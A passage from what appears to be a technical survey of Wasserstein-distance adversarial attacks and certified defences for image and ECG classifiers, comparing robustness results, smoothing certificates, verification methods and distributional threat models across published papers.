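The two groups that retested the 2019 classifiers were also proposing replacements. No outside group seems to have published a test of the Frank–Wolfe or constrained Sinkhorn classifiers, so the evidence for their robustness comes from attacks by the people who trained them.

The closest outside work is *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), which ran PGD with dual projection on CIFAR-10 classifiers trained against Lp attacks. Its main method adds a penalty on how much the classifier's internal features vary under attack. The penalty also improved accuracy under the Wasserstein attack, which was not used in training. The paper used the attack independently but didn't test any Wasserstein-trained classifier.

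Earlier comparisons need redoing as well. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (2019) found its certified defence less effective than the 2019 adversarial training against large perturbations on MNIST, but it tested both with an attack based on projected Sinkhorn. Dual projection reduces the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy to about 1%, so the ranking could well reverse.

Newer papers with similar titles don't necessarily fill the gap. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) is about shifts in the distribution of images. It measures changes to individual pixels in the L∞ norm and doesn't limit how far brightness moves within an image.

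### Shifts, rotations and blur

Small shifts and rotations partly motivated the use of the Wasserstein distance, so a classifier trained against Wasserstein attacks might also handle them better. Hu and colleagues tested this with fixed amounts of translation, rotation and Gaussian blur. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a standard classifier and of their Wasserstein-trained one, along with the average transport distance of each change.

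| Change | MNIST, standard | MNIST, trained | Distance | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, trained | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 92.8 | 0 | 94.8 | 84.4 | 0 |
| Shift by 5% of width | 97.8 | 91.2 | 1.0 | 94.5 | 84.0 | 1.0 |
| Shift by 10% | 85.8 | 82.3 | 2.2 | 94.5 | 84.0 | 2.0 |
| Shift by 20% | 48.3 | 49.3 | 4.2 | 93.6 | 81.7 | 3.7 |
| Rotation by 5° | 98.5 | 91.0 | 0.5 | 91.6 | 82.8 | 0.8 |
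| Rotation by 10° | 97.7 | 88.7 | 0.8 | 86.6 | 81.3 | 1.6 |
| Rotation by 20° | 91.9 | 79.1 | 1.5 | 64.1 | 70.6 | 2.8 |
| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 98.6 | 88.0 | 0.3 | 35.1 | 69.5 | 0.8 |
| Blur, 5 pixels wide | 93.1 | 75.1 | 1.0 | 17.8 | 35.1 | 1.6 |
| Blur, 7 pixels wide | 62.4 | 58.4 | 1.6 | 15.4 | 24.7 | 2.2 |

Training clearly improved accuracy against blur on CIFAR-10, from 35.1% to 69.5% at a width of 3 pixels. Hu and colleagues call this the only case where training was effective. On MNIST, the trained classifier did worse on every change except the largest shift, where the difference was 1 point.

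Their conclusion is slightly too negative for rotations on CIFAR-10. At 20°, the classifier trained against Wasserstein attacks was 70.6% accurate and the standard one 64.1%, even though the first started 10 points lower on clean images. At 5° and 10°, it lost fewer points than the standard classifier but was still less accurate. Final accuracy matters more than the size of the drop to someone choosing a classifier.

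These tests apply the same change to every image. They are much milder than the grid search by Engstrom and colleagues, which looked for the worst rotation and shift for each image. A good score here therefore doesn't imply robustness to an attacker who can choose the angle.

The changes are also large compared with the training radii. Frank–Wolfe training used a radius of 0.3 on MNIST, which equals the average distance of the mildest blur and is smaller than every other distance in the table. On CIFAR-10, even the mildest changes have distances more than 50 times the training radius of 0.005.

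For the classifier in the table, the comparison depends on how we read the training range of 0.1 to 10. If the range is a plain radius, it covers every distance listed. If it has to be divided by the pixel count, its upper end on MNIST is about 0.013, and the distance of the mildest blur is more than 20 times that. Their attack gives a more useful measure. At a radius of 1.02, about the distance of a 5% shift, it reduced the MNIST classifier's accuracy to 14%.

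One of the two explanations Hu and colleagues offer for the poor transfer is that adversarial training doesn't yet protect against a large enough radius. If so, better defences should eventually bring robustness to natural changes too. This is true almost by definition, since a classifier that withstands every perturbation within radius 1 also withstands every valid shift or blur within that radius. But training at radius 0.4 already collapsed on MNIST, and a ball of radius 1 may contain images that people would label differently.

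They also suggest that the Wasserstein ball is too general. Someone who knows that shifts and rotations will occur can add shifted and rotated images to the training data, which works well for those changes. Training against the Wasserstein ball doesn't require knowing the changes in advance, but the classifier then has to withstand many rearrangements that never occur in practice.

The results on standard classifiers support this second explanation. On CIFAR-10, a 5° rotation and the mildest blur both have an average distance of 0.8, but accuracy was 91.6% on the rotated images and 35.1% on the blurred ones. The amount of transport is evidently a poor predictor of how much a natural change will lower accuracy.

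The classifier may also have gained accuracy on blurred photographs because it trained on somewhat blurred images, since constrained Sinkhorn keeps the entropy term, which blurs images. The MNIST results count against this explanation, because accuracy under blur fell there. Testing the Frank–Wolfe-trained CIFAR-10 classifier on the same blurs would help to settle the question, since that attack adds almost no blur.

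To make the threat model more specific, Hu and colleagues propose requiring mass to move smoothly. In a shift or a rotation, neighbouring pixels move in nearly the same way, and in a blur the mass spreads outward evenly. Lens distortion and refraction also move mass smoothly. One version of this requirement is the limit described earlier on the variance of the moves, which isn't convex.

Hu and colleagues also describe a simpler, more improvised version, which applies a Gaussian filter to the gradient before each PGD step. The filter removes fine detail, so neighbouring pixels get similar changes in brightness. But smooth movement can change neighbouring pixels very differently. When a white digit shifts one pixel on a black background, the whole digit moves together, but the pixels along its edges change abruptly from black to white or back. A filtered attack might therefore fail to reproduce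 the shifts it was meant to imitate, and Hu and colleagues leave open how it relates to natural changes.

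## Certifying that no attack within a radius succeeds

Accuracy under attack gives only an upper limit on a classifier's true robustness, while a certificate gives a lower limit. The certificate proves that no allowed change to a given image within some radius alters the classifier's label, so it also covers attacks not yet invented. The certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least ε.

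### Why bounding each pixel fails

Many proof methods in 2019 start with an interval of possible values for each pixel. Under an L∞ budget of 0.01, a pixel with value 0.50 lies between 0.49 and 0.51. These methods pass the intervals through the network layer by layer and check whether any other label could get the highest score.

Wong and colleagues explained why interval bounds certify nothing for a Wasserstein ball. An attacker can empty any single pixel into its neighbours, or fill it from them, without leaving the ball. At a radius of 0.005, a typical CIFAR-10 image has a budget of about 7.2 units of brightness, and emptying or filling one colour value uses at most about one unit. Every interval is therefore 0 to 1, so the bounds also allow the all-black and all-white images. The attacker can make only a few such changes at once, but that limit is lost when each value has a separate interval.

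Other parts of these methods carry over. One family of proofs requires maximizing a linear function over the allowed set, and Wong and colleagues derived a simplified projected Sinkhorn iteration to do this. But these proofs also use intervals to bound the network's ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input.

The approach fails even at very small radii. At a radius of 0.0002 on CIFAR-10, one value can change by up to 0.29, about 37 times the 2/255 change covered by the L∞-certified classifier that Wong and colleagues attacked.

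### Writing a change as flows between neighbours

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, labels each with an ordinary "base" classifier, and returns the most common label. A small change to the image only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the result when a large majority of copies share a label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used Gaussian noise to certify 49% accuracy on ImageNet for changes with an L2 norm below 0.5.

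In *Wasserstein Smoothing*, Levine and Feizi adapted this idea to attacks that move pixel mass. They describe a change to an image by the net flow between each pair of horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels. Flow is positive when mass moves right or down and negative when it moves left or up. For an MNIST digit, this description takes 1,512 numbers, while a full transport plan has 614,656 entries.

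On a one-dimensional strip, the flow across each border is the difference between two cumulative sums:

δ_i = (x_1 + … + x_i) − (x′_1 + … + x′_i)

The strip (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) has cumulative sums (0.5, 1, 1) at the three borders, and the altered version (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) has (0.4, 0.8, 0.9). The flows are therefore (0.1, 0.2, 0.1), which add up to 0.4, the transport cost found earlier for the same pair.

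We can also describe each strip by its flows from a fixed reference, such as (1, 0, 0, 0). The clean strip becomes (0.5, 0, 0) and the altered one becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.1). The L1 distance between these descriptions is again 0.4. On a strip, this description is unique, so a Wasserstein ball becomes an L1 ball and any existing L1 certificate applies.

Images need one more step because their flows aren't unique. Sending 0.1 around a 2 × 2 block of pixels and back to the start uses four flows of 0.1 but leaves the image unchanged. The L1 norm of an arbitrary flow is therefore only an upper bound on the distance. The smallest norm is exact:

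W_1(x, x′) = min ‖δ‖₁ over all flows δ that turn x into x′

When the cost of a move is the city-block distance, which counts horizontal and vertical steps, any longer move can be split into one-pixel steps with the same total cost. Every image within radius ρ therefore has at least one flow description within L1 distance ρ of the clean image's description. The classifier's output depends only on the resulting image, not on which flow description produced it, so the L1 certificate covers every attack within the radius.

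Implementations add the noise directly to the image. Adding flows of (0.02, −0.01, 0.03) to the clean strip gives (0.48, 0.53, −0.04, 0.03). The total is still 1. The third pixel is negative, but this is harmless because the base classifier is trained on such inputs.

### From votes to a radius

The noise on each border follows a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off as exp(−|t|/b). Changing the flows by a total of ρ changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(ρ/b). If the winning label has a share p of the votes, an attack can at worst reduce it to p·e^(−ρ/b) and raise all the other labels together to (1 − p)·e^(ρ/b). The winner stays ahead as long as

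p ≥ e^(2ρ/b) (1 − p)

Two factors of √2 turn this into the published formula. A Laplace distribution with standard deviation σ has b = σ/√2. The other factor comes from the price of a move, since the 2019 attack uses straight-line distance. A diagonal step costs 2 in city-block distance and √2 in straight-line distance, and no move has a larger ratio. To cover a straight-line radius ε, the certificate must therefore cover a city-block radius of √2·ε. Substituting both gives

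certified radius = (σ/4) ln( p / (1 − p) )

With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.01, the radius is 0.0025 × ln 99, or about 0.0115. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, but many software libraries ask for the scale parameter b. Passing σ as b adds more noise than intended, so the calculated radius is still valid but smaller than it could be.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so Levine and Feizi estimate it with the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues. They use 1,000 noisy copies to pick the likely winning class and 10,000 more to find a lower limit on its share of the votes, at 95% confidence. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and is statistical, so each image has up to a 5% chance of receiving too large a radius. If the vote is too close, the classifier may abstain.

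The sample size also caps the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower limit on p is only about 0.9997, so the radius can't exceed about 2.03σ.

### Noise on flows or noise on pixels?

We can also get a certificate more directly, from an L1 bound. Moving one unit of mass lowers one pixel and raises another, so the L1 change is at most twice the transport cost. We can add independent Laplace noise to each pixel, certify an L1 radius, and halve it to get a Wasserstein radius. For the same p and σ, this radius is smaller than the flow certificate by a factor of √2, or about 0.0081 in the example above.

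In practice, the flow method gained more than this because its noise damages the picture less. Levine and Feizi consider the total brightness of a k × k patch, which might indicate whether part of a digit is there. Independent pixel noise gives this total a variance of k²σ². With flow noise, exchanges inside the patch cancel out and only those across the 4k pixel borders on its edge change the total, so the variance is 4kσ². For a 12 × 12 patch, the variance is 144σ² under pixel noise and 48σ² under flow noise. The advantage disappears for patches four pixels wide, and a single pixel has four times the variance under flow noise.

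The MNIST results from 2019 fit this explanation. The table gives accuracies in percent. The median radius is the largest radius at which at least half the test images have a certificate for the correct label.

| σ | Flow noise: base accuracy | Smoothed accuracy | Median radius | Pixel noise: base accuracy | Smoothed accuracy | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 97.94 | 98.71 | 0.0101 | 97.47 | 98.87 | 0.0062 |
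| 0.01 | 94.95 | 97.98 | 0.0132 | 89.32 | 97.44 | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 79.72 | 93.99 | 0.0095 | 67.08 | 91.11 | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 43.67 | 74.22 | 0 | 33.80 | 61.44 | 0 |

The best median certified radius was 0.0132 with flow noise, about twice the best with pixel noise. More noise raises the radius for a given vote share, but it also splits the votes, so beyond some noise level the radius falls.

At σ = 0.005, the median certified radius is 0.0101, the largest that 10,000 samples can certify. So for at least half the digits, all or nearly all of the 10,000 copies received the same label, and more samples might have produced a larger radius. With 100,000 samples, the limit would rise to about 0.013.

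### Certified radii on photographs

For colour images, Levine and Feizi add separate noise to the flows in each channel. Their proof assumes that the attacker preserves the mass of every channel, so it doesn't cover attacks that tint the image. They scale the whole image to sum to 1, which makes the radii comparable with those of Wong and colleagues. The last column converts each radius to brightness for a CIFAR-10 image with a total mass of 1,444.

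| σ | Base accuracy (%) | Smoothed accuracy (%) | Median radius | Brightness moved one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 86.02 | 87.01 | 0.000101 | 0.15 |
| 0.0001 | 82.08 | 83.39 | 0.000179 | 0.26 |
| 0.0002 | 75.46 | 77.57 | 0.000223 | 0.32 |
| 0.0005 | 65.12 | 68.75 | 0.000209 | 0.30 |
| 0.001 | 57.03 | 61.65 | 0.000127 | 0.18 |

The best median certified radius covers moving about a third of one fully bright colour value to the next pixel. Reaching it lowers clean accuracy to 77.57%, compared with about 95% for a standard classifier. On MNIST, the best median radius covers moving about 1.3 units of mass in a digit with a total mass of 100, and clean accuracy falls by only about one percentage point.

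These radii are far too small to cover natural changes. Hu and colleagues measured an average distance for a 5% shift of an MNIST digit that is about 75 times the largest median certified radius. On CIFAR-10, the distance for the same relative shift is more than a thousand times the certified radius, even after we divide it by three because they sum over the color channels.

### Accuracy under attack

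Levine and Feizi also attacked their smoothed classifiers with projected Sinkhorn, increasing the radius as in the 2019 tests. A vote count has no useful gradient, so they averaged the base classifier's probabilities over 128 noisy copies and followed the gradient of that average. After each step, they tested the smoothed classifier itself with 10,000 noisy copies and counted an abstention as a mistake.

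The accuracies appear in plots. On MNIST, smoothing with σ = 0.01 did better at every radius than the standard, binarised and L∞-certified classifiers. It also did better than adversarial training at small radii, but not at large ones. On a sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, smoothing did much better than no defence but worse than adversarial training.

The median radius that the smoothed classifier withstood was about two orders of magnitude larger than the median certified radius. Part of that gap probably exists because projected Sinkhorn is a weak attack. Levine and Feizi call their accuracies a lower bound because repeated random votes can produce extra mistakes. That is reasonable for the attack they ran, but a stronger attack could lower the accuracy further.

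The certificates don't have this problem because their proof doesn't use an attack. They also cover images produced by dual projection and Frank–Wolfe, even those with pixels above full brightness, as long as the images satisfy the mass and distance rules.

The 2020 retests didn't include the smoothed classifiers. The smallest fixed radii in those retests, 0.1 on MNIST and 0.001 on CIFAR-10, are also well above the certified medians. A useful test would run dual projection on a smoothed classifier, starting just outside its certified radius and averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image.

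### Sharper formulas for the same votes

The flow method can use newer L1 certificates. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives an L1 radius of −b ln(2(1 − p)) for Laplace noise, a formula it credits to earlier work. For any attack within this radius, the other labels together still have less than half the votes, so the winner has more than half. The older condition assumes that the attack raises the other labels' share and lowers the winner's share, each by the full factor, but both can't happen together when the shares sum to 1.

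With the same two factors of √2, the certified radius becomes −(σ/2) ln(2(1 − p)). For p = 0.99 and σ = 0.01, this is about 0.0196 instead of 0.0115. The published medians determine p, so we can recalculate the medians without running the classifiers again. The best MNIST median rises from 0.0132 to about 0.023, and the best CIFAR-10 median from 0.000223 to about 0.00038.

Uniform noise is another option. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) quotes an L1 radius of λ(p_A − p_B) for noise between −λ and λ, where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two labels. If all the remaining votes go to one rival, this gives a flow radius of about 0.61σ at p_A = 0.75, compared with 0.35σ for the sharper Laplace formula at the same standard deviation. At p_A = 0.99, Laplace noise is better, with 1.96σ against 1.20σ. Uniform noise may therefore suit photographs, where votes divide sooner,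 but it would require new base classifiers.

### Verifying the network itself

In *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021) used the same flows without the noise. An image equals its reference image plus a fixed matrix times the flows, so they can merge that matrix into the network's first layer. The merged network takes flows as input, and an existing L1 verifier can check it.

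This also gives useful intervals for first-layer units where pixel intervals fail. Suppose a unit multiplies four pixels in a row by weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Moving mass by one pixel changes the unit's output by the difference between neighbouring weights, which is at most 0.2 per unit of mass. At radius 0.1, the output can therefore change by at most 0.02, however the attacker divides the budget.

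The L1 ball still contains flows that would make some pixels negative. Excluding them makes the certified radius larger, by a factor of about 1.6 in one example with a linear classifier. If the verifier can also decide every case, the radius is exact. FROWN, the verifier that Wegel and colleagues used, can't decide every case, so the radius it certifies also depends on the reference image. They tried six references on 100 MNIST digits and found that the average radius was similar across references, but the radius for individual digits differed widely. Every radius is proven valid, so they could keep the largest for each digit.

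Wegel and colleagues report certified robustness around four times that of smoothing on a three-layer network with about 98% clean accuracy. This suggests a radius of about 0.05, though they give no table of radii. They use city-block distance, and if they didn't convert the smoothing results to match, the real advantage is closer to 2.8 times. They don't claim that their guarantees are better in general, because FROWN scales very badly with depth, whereas smoothing works with any classifier.

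### How the radii compare

Recent L1 certificates may also make the direct route competitive. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that an older Laplace method by Teng and colleagues certifies 60.4% of CIFAR-10 images at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 38.8% at 1.0. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, halving these radii and dividing by a total mass of 1,444 gives a median certified Wasserstein radius of about 0.00026. The paper's own method certifies 76.1% of images at an L1 radius of 3.0, which corresponds to a Wasserstein radius of about 0.001.

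| Method | Dataset | Approximate median radius |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise, *Wasserstein Smoothing* | MNIST | 0.0062 |
| Flow noise, *Wasserstein Smoothing* | MNIST | 0.0132 |
| Flow noise, recalculated with the sharper formula | MNIST | 0.023 |
| Verifier on flows, Wegel and colleagues | MNIST, small network | 0.05, inferred from the factor of four |
| Flow noise, *Wasserstein Smoothing* | CIFAR-10 | 0.00022 |
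| Flow noise, recalculated with the sharper formula | CIFAR-10 | 0.00038 |
| Pixel noise, Teng and colleagues, converted from L1 | CIFAR-10 | 0.00026 |
| *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, converted from L1 | CIFAR-10 | At least 0.001 |

The last figure needs the most caution because the method behind it replaces the classifier with a local linear approximation when calculating the effect of noise. Unless the proof also bounds the error of that approximation, the radius is an estimate rather than a guarantee.

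Some later Wasserstein certificates don't belong in this comparison. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds a classifier's overall accuracy when an attacker can change some images more than others, as long as the average change stays within a limit. It doesn't certify individual predictions, and it measures the distance between images in L2 rather than by how far their pixel mass moves.

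## Telling which kind of Wasserstein attack a paper reports

Papers use "Wasserstein robustness" for very different threat models. To judge a paper's robustness claim, a reader needs to know what the attack moves and where, and whether the limit applies to each image or to the whole test set.

The attacks described so far move brightness between the pixels of one image, and each image has its own budget. A distributional attack instead moves whole images by replacing test images with altered ones, and its budget limits the average distance between the originals and their replacements.

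### Two images with a shared budget

Suppose a test set contains two images, A and B, and a classifier labels both correctly. We measure the distance between an image and its replacement by the largest change to any pixel value, in steps on the 0–255 scale. The nearest image that fools the classifier is 12 steps from A and 40 from B. If the attacker can change each image by at most 8 steps, it can't cause a mistake on either, so accuracy under attack is 100%.

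If the limit of 8 applies to the average instead, the attacker has 16 steps in total for A and B. Replacing A takes 12, more than the per-image limit allowed. The remaining 4 are a tenth of what B needs, so the attacker can replace B a tenth of the time and leave it unchanged otherwise. The classifier then fails every time on A and a tenth of the time on B, so its accuracy is 45%.

The distance between the original set P and the altered set Q is:

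W_p(P, Q) = ( min over all pairings of the average of d^p )^(1/p)

where d is the distance between an image and its replacement. The example used p = 1. With p = 2, the average squared distance may be at most 64, which gives the attacker 128 in total. Replacing A takes 144, so the attacker can do it only eight ninths of the time, and accuracy is about 56%. At p = ∞ the limit applies to the largest distance, which is the ordinary limit per image. This p acts on distances between images, whereas the p in a pixel-mass budget acts on distances between pixels.

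### Charging for distance during training

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018) brought this threat model to adversarial training in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. They use the squared L2 distance between images and make any change of label infinitely expensive. Instead of fixing the budget, they set a price γ (not the entropy weight here) and look for the replacement z of each training image x that solves

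maximise L(θ, z, y) − γ‖z − x‖₂²

The trainer then updates the weights on z. The penalty γ plays the same role as the cost multiplier in dual projection, letting the attacker treat each image separately even though the images share a budget. It also gives a certificate that, for any budget ρ on the average squared distance, the worst average loss on a given set of images is at most γρ plus the average of the maximised values.

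The certificate requires the true maximum for each image. If the loss is smooth and the penalty on changing the image is high enough, the problem is concave and gradient ascent can find the maximum. Sinha and colleagues therefore used smooth activations instead of ReLUs, and on MNIST the problem was concave for 98% of the training images. Their classifier kept at least 99% clean accuracy. It withstood small L2 and L∞ attacks better than classifiers trained with standard methods, but did worse against large attacks.

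Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, argue that a transport penalty high enough to guarantee concavity keeps the replacements so close to the originals that training is nearly the same as ordinary training. They study lower penalties, where an attack can easily move images farther than necessary. Suppose an attack moves image A close to where B started and B close to where A started. Swapping the two replacements gives the same set of altered images at a lower transport cost. One of their methods therefore alternates gradient steps with reassigning replacements to originals.

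That reassignment makes sense only for a distributional attack, since in a pixel-mass attack each altered image must stay within the radius of its own original. The paper's experiments use CIFAR-10 and control tasks with uncertain physical parameters. They all move whole data points, so they don't test robustness to moved pixel mass.

### Finding mistakes and then spending the budget

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, split a distributional attack into two stages. The attacker first collects candidate replacements for each image. The paper's search follows the gradient toward several rival labels until the classifier makes a mistake, then repeatedly halves the interval between the last correct point and the first incorrect one to find a misclassified point closer to the original image. The attacker then solves a linear program to determine how much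 of each image's weight to move to each candidate within the shared budget. This is the calculation in the two-image example, extended to thousands of images.

They tested 18 classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection, with the L∞ distance between images. The table shows the lowest percent accuracy that any of their searches found for one ResNet-18 per dataset.

| Dataset and limit | Clean | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
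|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 84.59 | 12.89 | 25.19 | 55.54 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 65.45 | 0.00 | 4.09 | 27.68 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 52.92 | 0.00 | 2.65 | 25.26 |

The same CIFAR-10 classifier has 55.54% accuracy when the change to each image is limited to 8/255, and 12.89% when only the average change is. A reader who overlooked p could mistake the lower figure for the result of a much stronger attack. Both figures are upper bounds on accuracy under attack, because the search may miss misclassified images closer to the originals.

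At p = 2, their search gave the lowest accuracy on all 18 classifiers, apart from ties at zero on an undefended one. Accuracy under their search averaged 29.5% on CIFAR-10, 9.1% on CIFAR-100 and 17.7% on ImageNet, between 4 and 7 points below the next-best search. Their two-stage design also strengthened an older distributional attack, lowering accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 46.7% to 31.4%. We can't attribute the whole gain to the linear program, because the two-stage version also had more candidates to choose from.

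Le and colleagues also prove that the worst-case average loss can rank two classifiers in the opposite order from their robust accuracy. A certificate that limits this loss, like that of Sinha and colleagues, therefore can't establish which classifier has the higher robust accuracy. It can still give a rough limit on mistakes. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is at least log 2, or about 0.69, on any misclassified image, so a worst-case average of 0.1 allows mistakes on at most about 14% of the set.

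### Why the results don't carry over

Besides limiting an average, a distributional attack usually measures the change to an image differently from a pixel-mass attack.

A change to an image can be small in Wasserstein distance but large in L∞, or the reverse. In a typical CIFAR-10 image with a total mass of 1,444, moving all the brightness of one white pixel into a black neighbour shifts 3 units by one pixel, a Wasserstein radius of about 0.002 (3/1,444). But it changes both pixels by 255 steps, about 32 times the L∞ limit of 8. Brightening the left half of the image by 8 steps and darkening the right half by 8 stays within the L∞ limit, but it moves about 48 units of brightness an average of 16 pixels. That gives a Wasserstein radius of about 0.53, more than 100 times the largest CIFAR-10 radius that Wu and colleagues tested.

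Robustness to L∞ changes does guarantee robustness to pixel-mass attacks, but only to very small ones. No pixel value can change by more than the total mass moved, which is at most the absolute budget δ. A classifier that withstands every L∞ change of up to 8/255 on an image therefore withstands every pixel-mass attack on it with δ up to 0.031. For the same image, this δ corresponds to a radius of about 0.00002, about 1/46 of the smallest fixed radius in the 2020 tests.

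We could connect the two threat models by using pixel-mass transport as the distance between images. Sinha and colleagues show that a limit on the worst distributional loss also limits the average loss when each image has the same budget separately. With that distance, their inequality would cover pixel-mass attacks. Their training guarantee wouldn't apply directly, because it needs a strongly convex cost and the 1-Wasserstein distance isn't strongly convex. The reverse inference also fails, because robustness at a fixed radius around each image doesn't guarantee robustness against an attacker who can use several images' budgets on one.

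### Letting mass appear and disappear

The attack in Subramanyam's *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense* moves mass within one image, but with a looser constraint on the total mass. The basic version takes one gradient-sign step and then projects the result with Sinkhorn iterations. The reported experiments use 10 such steps with 10 Sinkhorn iterations each, so they don't measure a single-step attack.

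The projection uses unbalanced transport, which penalises a mismatch between the plan and the two images instead of forbidding it:

minimise ⟨Π, C⟩ + γ Σ_ij Π_ij log Π_ij + τ D(row sums, x) + τ D(column sums, z)

Here γ is the entropy weight again, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when its two inputs match. If the plan omits one unit of an image's mass, D rises by 1. With the published setting of τ = 0.01, deleting a unit at one pixel and creating it at another adds 0.02 to the objective, while moving it by one pixel adds 1, so the attacker has little reason to transport anything.

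The bound has the same weakness. Subramanyam scales the plan to sum to 1 and limits its transport cost to 0.2, but this cost counts only the mass that the plan moves. The printed update for the final image also adds a positive amount to every pixel, although the derivative above it implies a minus sign. With either sign, the update shifts every pixel in the same direction, which changes the total mass. Subramanyam acknowledges that the distances aren't comparable with those of Wong and colleagues or Hu and colleagues, so the 0.2 isn't a radius in their sense.

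Under this bound, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 1.7% on MNIST, from 94.8% to zero on CIFAR-10 and from 61.6% to 3.4% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. On MNIST, accuracy fell to 0.0% for the classifier by Wong and colleagues and to 4.66% for the one by Hu and colleagues. Another table gives the same two figures as the accuracy of a standard classifier under those groups' attacks. One of the two labels is probably wrong, so the paper provides no reliable comparison with the attack by Hu and colleagues. The paper cites dual projection and Frank–Wolfe but doesn't test them.

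Subramanyam also trained an MNIST classifier on the attacked images. Its 85.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of Lp attacks, is evidence of Lp robustness. The two earlier Wasserstein-trained classifiers fell to almost zero under the same attacks. A plot also shows that Subramanyam's classifier withstands the attack by Hu and colleagues better than a standard or L∞-trained classifier, but its accuracy under dual projection is unknown.

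### Moving mass along a time series

Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, used an attack called Wasserstein PGD on classifiers of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Le and colleagues use the abbreviation W-PGD for another group's distributional attack, so the name alone doesn't identify the threat model.

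An ECG is a one-dimensional signal, so the attacker can compute the Wasserstein distance from the two signals' running totals, without solving for a transport plan.

After each PGD step, Wang and colleagues clip every reading to an L∞ limit and then lower the Wasserstein distance by gradient descent until it is within the radius. The descent can stop before it reaches the radius, and if it does reach it, the resulting signal is allowed but not necessarily the nearest allowed one. Because the attack depends on both the L∞ limit and the Wasserstein radius, a reader needs both to interpret a success rate.

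The formula also assumes that both signals have the same total, but the paper describes no step that keeps the total fixed. If the total changes, the result depends on where the change occurs. In a signal of 96 readings, raising only the first by 0.01 raises all 96 running totals by 0.01, so the formula gives 0.96. Raising only the last by the same amount gives 0.01. ECG voltages can also be negative, which doesn't fit the idea of mass.

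The highest success rates were 100% on the five-class dataset ECG5000, and 62% and 74% on the two-class datasets ECG200 and ECGFiveDays. On the two-class datasets, success rose and then fell as the limits grew, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the search space becoming too large. The drop comes from the search, as with the MNIST classifier whose accuracy rose with the radius, so the ECG classifiers may be more vulnerable than these rates suggest.

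In most settings the attack also succeeded more often than L∞ PGD. The L∞ limit in this comparison was the largest pixel change in any of the Wasserstein examples, so the L∞ ball contained all of those examples and PGD must have missed some of them. The result shows that the Wasserstein attack searched better than this PGD baseline, but it doesn't show that the Wasserstein ball is more dangerous.

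The paper also adapts Wasserstein smoothing to time series, averaging predictions over 100 noisy copies of each signal. At a noise level of σ = 0.01, the share of signals with a certificate fell as the radius grew but levelled off beyond 0.1. A certificate at 0.1 requires the other labels' combined share of the vote to be below one trillionth, which 100 samples can't establish. Even if all 100 copies agree, the 95% lower confidence limit on the winning label's share is about 0.97, which certifies a radius of only about 0.012. The paper describes no such limit, so its larger radii are estimates rather than guarantees.

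As a practical defence, smoothing with σ = 0.1 recovered some of the successfully attacked signals, but the gain was small once the attack's distance passed 0.06.

Wang and colleagues compared their attack only with L∞ PGD and a version without the clipping step, not with the 2020 methods. If someone first shifted the readings to be nonnegative, dual projection would take little compute on these signals, because a full transport plan for 96 readings has 9,216 entries, less than half as many as the 5 × 5 window needs for an MNIST digit.
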